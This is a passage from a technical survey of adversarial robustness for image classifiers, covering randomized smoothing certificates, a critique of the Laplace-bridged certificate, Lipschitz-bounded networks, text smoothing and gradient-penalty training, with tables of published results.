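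Carlini and colleagues reduce the problem by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further and fine-tune on the denoised images with the highest loss. They draw a random noise vector, shift it in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and train on the new denoised image. A single shift is enough in most of their experiments. The method resembles ordinary adversarial training, except that it changes the noise instead of the image.

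### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2025

When Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, no other kind of certificate had worked on that dataset at full resolution. Their summary table also shows what a user gives up by choosing a larger σ:

| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Largest radius possible at this σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
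| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 1.91 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% | 3.81 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 3.81 |

The last column is the ceiling for 100,000 unanimous votes. (The published table gives σ = 0.50 and 57% clean accuracy for the radius of 2.0. That must be a slip, because no certificate at σ = 0.5 could reach 2.0 with that many votes. The values for σ = 1.0 fit.)

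Clean accuracy falls by 10 points when σ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and by another 13 when it rises to 1.0. Each σ corresponds to a separate classifier. No single classifier achieves both 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0, although summary tables that report the best σ for each radius, including the two below, can suggest otherwise.

Hedayatnia and colleagues compare most of the training methods on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives the clean accuracy of the classifier with the best result at radius 1.0.

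| Method | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 | 66.0 |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 | 62.2 |
| MACER | 71.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| Consistency | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 | 52.3 |
| Diffusion denoiser, off-the-shelf classifier | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 | 62.0 |
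| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 72.8 |
| Diffusion denoiser, worst-case fine-tuning | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 | 75.2 |

Better training nearly doubles certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 compared with plain augmentation. The denoiser with an unmodified classifier does about as well as a network trained with noise from the start, which is useful for anyone who can't retrain. Adversarial training still leads at the two smaller radii, and the 2025 method at the two larger ones.

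On ImageNet, the denoising methods compare with the 2019 results as follows:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation (2019) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser, off-the-shelf classifier | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Diffusion denoiser, worst-case fine-tuning (2025) | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

Much of the progress in randomized smoothing comes from better image models, while the certificate itself has stayed the same. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy rose from 57% in 2019 to 79% in 2025. The 2025 system puts a denoiser with 552 million parameters in front of a classifier with 87 million.

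The small differences between methods should be treated with some caution. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the increase from 68% to 74% is six images, and the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points. On CIFAR-10 they certified 500 images, so the 3.8-point gain at radius 1.0 is 19 images. The figures for the older CIFAR-10 methods come from their own papers, so the table is not a single controlled experiment.

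The most striking certified accuracies published since then are from Lin and colleagues (2026). They report 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 75.2% at 1.0, using a network trained without noise and less than a tenth of the usual time.

### Is the Laplace-bridged certificate sound?

The method of Lin and colleagues, Laplace-bridged smoothing, replaces the noisy copies with a formula for how the network should respond to noise. It has three steps:

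1. It runs the network once on the clean image and approximates everything up to the last layer by a straight line, using the Jacobian. If that part of the network were linear, Gaussian noise in the input would produce roughly Gaussian noise in the class scores.
2. It replaces the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the "Laplace bridge".
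3. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the leading class comes out on top, computes a lower confidence bound from that count and puts the bound into the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Sampling from a ten-class Dirichlet distribution takes far less computation than running a network, so certification time fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. With a small network on a Raspberry Pi 4, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

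The third step is flawed because the theorem requires a lower bound on the share of real noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to class A, while the confidence bound here covers only the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples. The certificate subtracts no allowance for a mismatch between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's actual behaviour under noise, so the bound would be valid for the real share only if the two matched.

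Lin and colleagues prove a theorem about only the second step of the approximation. It bounds the distance between the Gaussian-based distribution and the Dirichlet one when the variance of the class scores is small, up to a constant that the certificate does not use. They justify the straight-line approximation in the first step for small noise but do not bound its error. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, and the method certifies changes of length 1 at that noise level.

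Their own results show how large the error is. The 8.4% at the start of this section comes from counting real votes, at the same σ, on a network without noise training. The Laplace-bridged method gives 85.4% for that setting. So for about 77% of the images, it predicts that the correct class wins more than half the noisy votes, but there is no such majority in a count of 100,000 votes.

The certificate does not plausibly describe a classifier that takes its predicted class from one evaluation of the clean image, as the method does. Such a result would conflict with what attacks can do to ordinary networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 0.2% accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels. Every change within that budget has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.87, so a certified accuracy of 75.2% at radius 1.0 is not credible for a similar network, even allowing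 for differences in architecture. The smoothing theorem does not support the certificate either, because the method builds a new straight-line approximation at every image, so there is no single base classifier whose votes the certificate could describe.

Another warning sign is that the reported accuracies fall slightly when the network is trained with noise, whereas accuracies based on real votes rise sharply. The figures are better read as the output of a fast heuristic than as certified accuracies, and they don't belong in a ranking with the tables above. Lin and colleagues criticise an earlier fast method, which trained a second network to predict the vote counts, for lacking formal guarantees, but their own method lacks them too.

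Voracek (2024) shortens certification while keeping the guarantee valid. It uses confidence bounds that hold however early the counting stops, so easy images need fewer votes. Lin and colleagues found that this cut certification time from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and from about 124 seconds to 25 on ImageNet, while certified accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the standard method's.

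### Large images and the ℓ∞ norm

Even with better training, the change per coordinate that randomized smoothing can certify gets smaller as images get larger. An ℓ2 radius of r covers changes of only r/√d per coordinate in an image with d coordinates, as the previous section explained. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* notes that the ℓ2 radii achieved in practice are similar for small and large images, so the ℓ∞ radius shrinks toward zero as images grow.

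With 99% of the votes for the right class, certifying the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires σ of at least 0.75 on a CIFAR-10 image and at least 5.2 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so no classifier could label the photograph through that much noise.

In 2020 several groups, including Yang and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues, proved that the problem is intrinsic to standard smoothing certificates. Replacing the Gaussian, which suits the ℓ2 norm, with another noise distribution therefore does not remove it. Researchers call this problem the ℓ∞ barrier or the curse of dimensionality.

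Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that larger images can tolerate more noise. Shrinking a photograph from 224 pixels a side to 56 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels divides the σ of the noise in each pixel by four. A classifier that copes with a given σ on the small image could therefore cope with four times as much on the large one, and the ℓ2 radius would also be four times as large, which would exactly cancel the factor of √d. The argument works as long as the extra pixels add no detail that the classifier needs and σ is raised in proportion to the image's side length. In the experiments above, σ is at most 1 for both datasets.

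*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* addresses the barrier by also using the base classifier's vote under a second noise distribution, whose samples never exceed some length T. If the classifier is nearly always right under this shorter noise, it cannot be the worst-case half-space from the standard proof, so the provable radius grows. The paper proves that the ℓ2 radius can reach 0.02σ√d for large enough d, which is 0.02σ per coordinate regardless of image size. At σ = 0.5, this is about 2.5 pixel levels out of 255.

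This result has a demanding condition, which is that the base classifier must make essentially no errors on any noise shorter than T, where T is large enough to include a fixed share of the ordinary Gaussian noise. The method's certificates are valid even when the condition fails, because they use the measured votes, but the radius is then not guaranteed to grow with √d. Earlier researchers tried using the size of the smoothed classifier's gradient as the extra information, but according to the same paper, the improvement was marginal and took many samples.

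### Classes that lose ground

Smoothing also moves the boundaries between classes unevenly. A flat boundary stays where it is, but when one class occupies a corner or a pocket surrounded by another class, the noise pushes points out of it in several directions, so the smoothed region is smaller than the original.

Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier returns A exactly when k particular coordinates are all positive. At a point where each of those coordinates equals s, a noisy copy stays in A's region with probability Φ(s/σ)^k. The smoothed classifier returns A only if this exceeds one half:

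| Coordinates k | Smallest s at which A still wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.54σ |
| 10 | 1.50σ |
| 100 | 2.46σ |

With one coordinate, the boundary is flat and smoothing does not move it. With 100, the corner of A's region moves inward by almost two and a half standard deviations in every coordinate, and the space it leaves becomes part of class B's region. A region bounded on all sides disappears once σ is large enough.

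Mohapatra and colleagues named this the hidden cost of randomized smoothing. They prove that the shrinking makes accuracy unequal between classes, and that adding noise during training does not necessarily fix this, because the training objective does not match the smoothed prediction rule. Average certified accuracy can hide the problem entirely. If smoothing lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on one class and raises it by 10 on each of three others, the average over equally common classes stays the same. Anyone who deploys a smoothed classifier should therefore check each class separately, particularly when some errors matter more than others.

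### What the average certified radius rewards

Many papers on smoothing compare methods by average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over all test images, with a radius of zero for any image not classified correctly. ACR is attractive because it summarises the whole curve of accuracy against radius in one number. Hedayatnia and colleagues, for instance, report an ACR of 2.886 at σ = 1.0 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

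Sun and colleagues argue that ACR is a poor metric, partly because a useless classifier can achieve an arbitrarily high score. A classifier that calls every digit a "1" is right about a tenth of the time, and it gets the maximum radius on those images because all its noisy votes agree. With 10,000 votes the maximum is 3.2σ, so the ACR is about 0.32σ. At σ = 10 that is 3.2, more than the figure above. This shows that a few very large radii can make up for many failures, although researchers would spot this case immediately from its low clean accuracy.

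ACR also rewards improvement on images that are already easy. With σ = 1, raising the correct class's share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76 to the radius, while raising it from 45% to 55%, which turns a failure into a certified success, adds only 0.13. A training method can therefore raise its ACR by concentrating on easy images and neglecting hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that existing methods do this, and matched the best ACR on CIFAR-10 by deliberately discarding hard examples during training.

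Reporting certified accuracy at several stated radii, as in the tables above, avoids the most serious distortion, because an image counts once however large its radius. The researcher still chooses the radii. Results are easiest to interpret when reported at a fixed σ alongside the clean accuracy.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The alternative to smoothing is to build a network with a known bound on its own Lipschitz constant. One evaluation gives both the prediction and the certified radius, which is again a margin divided by that bound. The radius is useful only if the bound is close to the true constant, and the product of the layers' constants usually isn't.

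*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the loose product by using layers that preserve distances. The main layers are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. An ordinary gradient step would leave a matrix no longer orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues multiply it by a small rotation at each step. They compute this rotation with a few terms of a series and correct the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the data.

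Image networks also need to combine information from neighbouring pixels, normally with convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image (and possibly flips its sign). LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Its nonlinear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

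This design made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, the best earlier network of this type in their comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy, and LipNeXt reaches 22.4%. Smoothing remains well ahead at this radius:

| ImageNet, radius 1.0 | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Evaluations per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 37% | 57% | about 100,000 |
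| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 64% | 79% | about 10,000 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 22.4% | 41.0% | 1 |

The built-in bound does better at small radii. A second LipNeXt network, trained on ImageNet for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with extra training images from a diffusion model, the largest network has 92.7% clean accuracy, well above any smoothed classifier in the earlier table. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a radius of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. Smoothing is better at 0.42, since its certified accuracy is 63.4% even at 0.5.

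One of Hu and colleagues' two criticisms of smoothing is that its guarantees are probabilistic. They put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and consider even that unacceptable where security is critical. They also say that a lower rate would require far more noisy copies. This is overstated, because doubling the number of copies is enough to cut α, the allowed failure probability, from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same maximum radius.

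Their complaint about computation is harder to answer. Smoothing needs thousands of evaluations per image, which rules out many uses. It has also limited the research, since most papers certify at most 1,000 test images, and the samples behind the tables above are small for this reason. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends mostly on the radius. For protection against only very small changes, a network with a built-in bound gives a guaranteed answer immediately. For a radius of 1.0 on photographs, no other method in this comparison comes close to smoothing.

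### Text

Words have no natural ℓ2 distance, so smoothing a text classifier needs a different kind of noise. One option is to hide most of the words at random. Suppose a review has 50 words and each noisy copy shows the classifier only 5 of them. If an attacker changes one word, it is visible in 10% of the copies and can't affect the other 90% of the votes. If the attacker changes six words, at least one is visible in 48.7% of the copies, so a correct class that starts with 99% of the votes still has a majority. The number of visible words sets the noise level, as σ does in Gaussian smoothing. Showing 25 words makes classification easier, but a single changed word then appears in half the copies and the certificate fails.

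This gives text classifiers a guarantee measured in changed words instead of distance. The guarantee is much less useful against paraphrase, which can alter most of a sentence while keeping its meaning. Chatbots are harder to protect this way because they produce free text, and a vote needs a fixed set of answers. SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the chatbot's responses show a successful attack. Its guarantee assumes that an attack string stops working once enough of its characters change. The Gaussian theorem for images requires no such assumption about the attack.

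## How does a gradient penalty work, and does it make networks robust?

Randomized smoothing gets its guarantee from a vote over noisy copies of the input, however erratic the base network is. A gradient penalty changes the network itself by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the size of a gradient. Prediction then takes a single forward pass but comes with no guarantee, so the evidence that the method works is mainly that attacks on the trained networks fail.

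### The worst case to first order

Let g again stand for the input gradient ∇ℓ(x), and suppose an attacker may add any v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε. If we keep only the slope term of the Taylor expansion, the highest loss the attacker can reach is

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+v) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon} g^\top v \;=\; \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_* .$$

The last step follows from the definition of the dual norm, ‖·‖\_\*, so the penalty is the ℓ2 norm of g for an ℓ2 budget and the ℓ1 norm of g for an ℓ∞ budget.

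A gradient penalty minimises the right-hand side, so it avoids the search for v that adversarial training needs at every step to minimise the left-hand side.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for small ε, averaging the training loss on a clean image and on its attacked copy amounts to adding a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖\_\*. Training on single-step sign attacks therefore corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty, and training on ℓ2 attacks corresponds to double backpropagation with an unsquared norm.

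Random noise has a much weaker effect, because the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel. In the first section's example of a small colour image, an attacker could raise the loss by about 0.92, while moving each pixel by the same amount in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.017.

Many implementations square the norm. Finlay and Oberman justify this by replacing the fixed budget with a price. The attacker may make a change of any size but pays ‖v‖²/(2δ) for it. If the curvature is at most C everywhere, and δ is less than 1/C, the attacker's best net gain is at most

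$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|g\|_*^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta C}.$$

The squared penalty gives more weight to images with large gradients than the plain penalty does. An image with a gradient norm of 10 adds ten times as much to the plain penalty as an image with a norm of 1, and a hundred times as much to the squared one.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the large gradients of ordinary networks partly to how the weights are initialised. The initial weights of a unit with d inputs are usually drawn at a size of about 1/√d, which keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer. If the unit's inputs are d pixels, the derivative with respect to each pixel has a size of about 1/√d, so the absolute values of the derivatives add up to about √d. They prove that this sum grows at the same rate in a wide class of deep ReLU networks before training.

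One experiment tested whether the gradient's growth with input dimension persists after training. It used CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. This added no information, yet the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d. Strong enough adversarial training removed the growth.

### Which gradient to penalise

The penalty above applies to the gradient of the loss. With the usual log loss, this gradient is

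$$g = J^\top (p-y),$$

where J is the Jacobian of the class scores, p holds the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss gradient is only about a hundredth of the difference between rows of J. A loss-gradient penalty therefore fades on images that the network already classifies confidently.

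A Jacobian penalty does not fade in this way. It usually takes the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries of J, so it limits how fast every class score can change, and it needs no labels. But it also penalises changes that can't affect the answer. Adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make J much larger.

Computing the exact penalty takes one backward pass per class, which means a thousand passes for an ImageNet classifier. Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it from random projections instead. Draw a random vector u of length 1 with one entry for each of the m classes, and use one backward pass to find the gradient of the weighted sum of scores uᵀz. That gradient is uᵀJ, and

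$$\|J\|_F^2 = m\;\mathbb{E}_u\big[\|u^\top J\|_2^2\big],$$

so a single random u already gives an unbiased estimate. On a small network for handwritten digits, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy or Jacobian norm between the exact penalty and the estimate from one projection.

*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) likewise reports no loss of accuracy from random projection. It also finds that penalising the Jacobian of the raw scores works somewhat better than penalising that of the probabilities. The fading effect may explain this, since probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely change when the scores do.

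The evidence favours penalising the loss gradient for robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested a penalty on the differences between the rows of J, which does not change when the same function is added to every score. At high penalty strengths, the loss-gradient penalty gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

### Penalties on a critic

Gradient penalties are also widely used in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator, or critic, learns to tell them from real ones. The penalty applies to the gradient of the critic's output D(x) with respect to the image x.

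In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic D estimates the distance between the distributions of real and generated images. The estimate is the maximum, over all critics with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, of D's average on real images minus its average on generated ones. Suppose every real image is at 0 on a line and every generated image is at 2. A critic with slope −1 gives the correct distance of 2, but one with slope −10 would give 20, and without a limit on the slope the estimate would have no maximum.

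WGAN-GP, the 2017 version of the method, enforces the limit with the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\|\nabla D(\hat x)\|_2 - 1\big)^2\Big],$$

where each x̂ is a random point on the line between a real and a generated image. The target is 1 because a flatter critic would underestimate the distance. In the example, a slope of −0.5 would give 1 instead of 2.

The R1 penalty pushes the critic's gradient norm towards zero by adding (γ/2)‖∇D(x)‖₂² to the critic's loss, on real images only. Once the generator matches the real distribution, no critic can tell real images from generated ones, so the ideal critic is flat. A critic that still has a slope at the real images would push the generator away from them again. R2 applies the same penalty to generated images.

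*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent GAN design, R3GAN, that combines R1 and R2. The paper's own method changes the critic's objective but keeps the WGAN-GP penalty. In all these methods, the penalty is meant to give the generator a usable training signal, not to make the network resist attacks. A target gradient norm of 1, as in WGAN-GP, would make little sense for a classifier, because it would steepen the loss wherever the gradient is already small.

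### Computing the penalty during training

Training adjusts the weights w, so it needs to know how the penalty changes with w. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, which makes this a mixed second derivative. Double backpropagation finds it without ever writing out the full matrix of second derivatives:

1. Run the network on the image and compute the loss ℓ(x).
2. Run backpropagation down to the input to get g, and keep a record of every operation in this backward pass.
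3. Compute the penalty from g and add it to the loss.
4. Run backpropagation through the whole record, including the backward pass of step 2, to get the derivative of the total with respect to w.
5. Update the weights.

Keeping the record takes memory, and some software cannot differentiate every operation twice. Finlay and Oberman avoid the second differentiation with a finite difference. They take the unit vector d = g/‖g‖₂, move the image a short distance h along it and use

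$$\|g\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

Both terms on the right are ordinary losses, so backpropagation gives their derivatives with respect to w. The method treats d as a constant here, although d also depends on w. For small h this causes negligible error, because d is the unit vector that maximises gᵀd, and a small change in d near the maximum leaves gᵀd unchanged to first order.

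For ℓ∞ attacks, the direction d is sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of coordinates. The finite difference then approximates ‖g‖₁/√N, and the strength λ can absorb the constant factor 1/√N.

The approximation is not exact for a finite h, but the error is useful because it makes the finite difference also penalise curvature in the direction of the gradient. In one dimension, with a slope of 1 and a curvature of H, the difference quotient is 1 + hH/2. At h = 0.01, the value Finlay and Oberman use on CIFAR-10, the quotient is 1.02 for a curvature of 4 and 2.0 for a curvature of 200, so only very strong curvature has much effect at this step size.

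### When a small gradient is enough

A small gradient at an image limits the loss only as far as the linear approximation holds. Finlay and Oberman measure the error of that approximation with

$$\omega(\varepsilon) = \sup_{x,\;\|v\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell(x+v) - \ell(x) - g^\top v ,$$

the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear prediction within a distance ε of any image. If the answer flips at a loss of ℓ₀, then no change of size less than ε can flip it as long as

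$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x) - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\|g\|_*} \;\ge\; \varepsilon .$$

A network is therefore robust if the gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) is large and both the gradient and ω are small. Ordinary training enlarges the gap and the penalty shrinks the gradient, but neither directly controls ω, except through the error of the finite difference.

The softmax temperature shows why the gap matters as much as the gradient. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales the results to add up to 1. Dividing the scores by a temperature T first makes the probabilities more even when T is large and more extreme when T is small, but it never changes which class has the highest probability.

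Suppose there are two classes, the correct class leads by 4 points, and each unit of movement toward the boundary reduces the lead by 2. The answer then flips at a distance of 2 for every T. Let the loss be the probability of the wrong class minus that of the right one, a version of the loss that Finlay and Oberman use for their bounds. This loss crosses zero exactly where the answer flips.

| Temperature | Gap | Slope at the image | Steepest slope on the way | Gap ÷ steepest slope |
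|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 10 | 0.10 |

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, as in the defence described in the first section, but leaves the network exactly as easy to fool. Lowering it to 0.1 makes the slope at the image vanish, because the probabilities stay at 0 and 1 until just before the boundary. The last column gives the distance that the Lipschitz bound guarantees. For a fixed set of scores, this distance approaches zero only at low temperatures, although Finlay and Oberman state that it does so at both extremes. At high temperatures, the gap and the slope shrink in proportion.

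The low-temperature case has misled researchers. Defensive distillation trains a network at a high temperature and then runs it at the ordinary temperature, which has roughly the effect of the bottom row. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the gradients of such networks were often too small for the computer to represent. The fast gradient sign method then returned the image unchanged, so the network looked robust, but adversarial examples made for a different network fooled it easily.

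A gradient penalty could in principle go wrong in a similar way, because multiplying all the scores by ten brings both the log loss and its gradient close to zero at every image that is already well inside the right region. High temperatures are not a danger, because they raise the log loss, to 0.67 at T = 100 in the example, and training reduces that loss. Training images near a boundary or on the wrong side of it limit how far training can scale up the scores, since their loss rises steeply. Experiments have to show whether this limit is enough, and attacks that don't rely on gradients are the natural check.

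### Early experiments

Ross and Doshi-Velez ran one of the first systematic tests of double backpropagation as a defence. They trained a small convolutional network on three datasets of digits and letters, and compared the squared ℓ2 penalty with distillation and with adversarial training on single-step attacks.

In their experiments, the penalised networks held up best against strong attacks made for other networks, and often did better than the adversarially trained ones. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients, and those attacks also fooled every other network. On images of house numbers, networks trained with both the penalty and adversarial training best resisted attacks that used their own gradients.

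Eleven people also labelled digits that had been altered until a network misread them. They took MNIST digits altered to fool the penalised network for the attacker's target 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. This suggests that an attacker had to make a more meaningful change to fool the penalised network. But the study was tiny, and on a related measure of how reasonable the mistakes were, the differences between the two networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08.

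The accuracy tests used only single-step attacks, not PGD, so by today's standards they are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the penalty works at least as well as adversarial training.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did use PGD. They trained many copies of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the training method and its strength, and plotted accuracy against vulnerability. The curves for the ℓ1 penalty, the ℓ2 penalty, single-step adversarial training and PGD training nearly coincided. Matching the penalty's norm to the attack made little difference, because the gradient's ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms were almost exactly proportional across networks.

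This is good evidence for the first-order theory, but at a very small budget. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8 levels, where curvature can matter far more. Gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, so part of the smoothness that training produces does not carry over to new images.

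### Larger budgets and gradient-free attacks

Finlay and Oberman tested the finite-difference penalty on CIFAR-10 at 2 and 8 levels. For each of 1,000 images they ran four attacks and kept the one that succeeded with the smallest change. Besides PGD and another gradient-based attack, these included the Boundary attack, which needs no gradients, and LogBarrier, which approaches the image from outside. Converted to accuracies, the results are:

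| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |

The penalty clearly produces real robustness. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as slightly better, by about 5%, but this understates the gap at 8 levels, where the network adversarially trained for 8 levels is almost 13 points ahead. The network adversarially trained for 2 levels beats the stronger penalty in all three columns, although its lead of 1.7 points at 2 levels could be due to chance with 1,000 images.

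The penalised network was more robust in the ℓ2 norm, with an average distance of 0.81 to the nearest adversarial example, against 0.74 for the best adversarially trained network. But the comparison is uneven, because the penalised network was trained specifically for ℓ2 and the adversarially trained networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The penalised network also made more errors on clean images, 20.3% against 16.3%.

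PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but other attacks found a closer one for a significant share. Evaluating with PGD alone would therefore have somewhat overstated the robustness.

The theoretical bound is less reliable than the attacks. Nobody can compute ω exactly for a deep network, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling and extrapolating to the extreme, and they call the resulting bounds heuristic. For the network with λ = 0.1, the bound implies at most 19.4% errors at 2 levels, but their attacks produced 24.9%.

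Randomized smoothing, with the penalised network as the base classifier, provided a valid proof of robustness. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the penalised network's certified accuracy was 37%, compared with 8% for the ordinary network and 43% for the noise-trained network of Cohen and colleagues. The penalty thus makes a network considerably better at handling Gaussian noise, though training on noise works better still.

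The finite difference also made training on ImageNet feasible, taking about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The results there are much weaker. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. By this measure, the stronger penalty raised accuracy at 2 levels from 9.8% to 47.2%, but accuracy at 8 levels reached only 4.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%. Finlay and Oberman lacked the resources to train an adversarial baseline on ImageNet, so their experiments don't show how far the penalty fell behind adversarial training there.

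### A transformer on ImageNet

Until 2024, most researchers regarded gradient penalties as clearly inferior to adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, challenge that view with a simple version of the method. They minimise

$$0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1 ,$$

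where ε is 4/255 and s = 0.225 is the constant that rescales pixel values before they enter the network. Apart from the weights, this is the first-order formula for an ℓ∞ attack. They use exact double backpropagation and train only on natural images, with the usual random crops and distortions but no attacks.

Their network is a Swin transformer, a modern image classifier that processes an image in small windows. Both robust networks started from an ordinary pretrained one. Under AutoAttack, the accuracies were:

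| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (three-step PGD) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At the standard budget of 4 levels, the penalty reaches 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with about 60% of the computation. The adversarial training baseline is strong because it follows the best published recipe and matches the result of the public model that the recipe's developers released. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

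The gap widens with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1 level to 4.5 at 4 levels, as we would expect from a first-order method. Under PGD, the gap stays below 10 points for budgets up to 32 levels.

Given the history of small-gradient defences, gradient masking is a concern, but several checks provide evidence against it. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack and others that don't use the log loss. Doubling the number of steps for the rest raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The penalised network's accuracy was 63.6% under attacks made for the adversarially trained network and 54% under attacks made for the penalised network itself. With masking, we would expect the transferred attacks to be more effective, as they were against the distilled networks above. Accuracy also falls smoothly to zero as the attack budget grows.

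These checks make a large hidden weakness unlikely, but they do not prove that there is none. As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the result or designed an attack specifically to break it.

On CIFAR-10, at 8 levels, training with the penalty gave 77.7% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 69.8% and 42.1%. The adversarial training baseline looks weak here, so the ImageNet comparison is more convincing. Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network had 83.7% clean accuracy and 54.0% under their attacks, although the networks and attacks differ.

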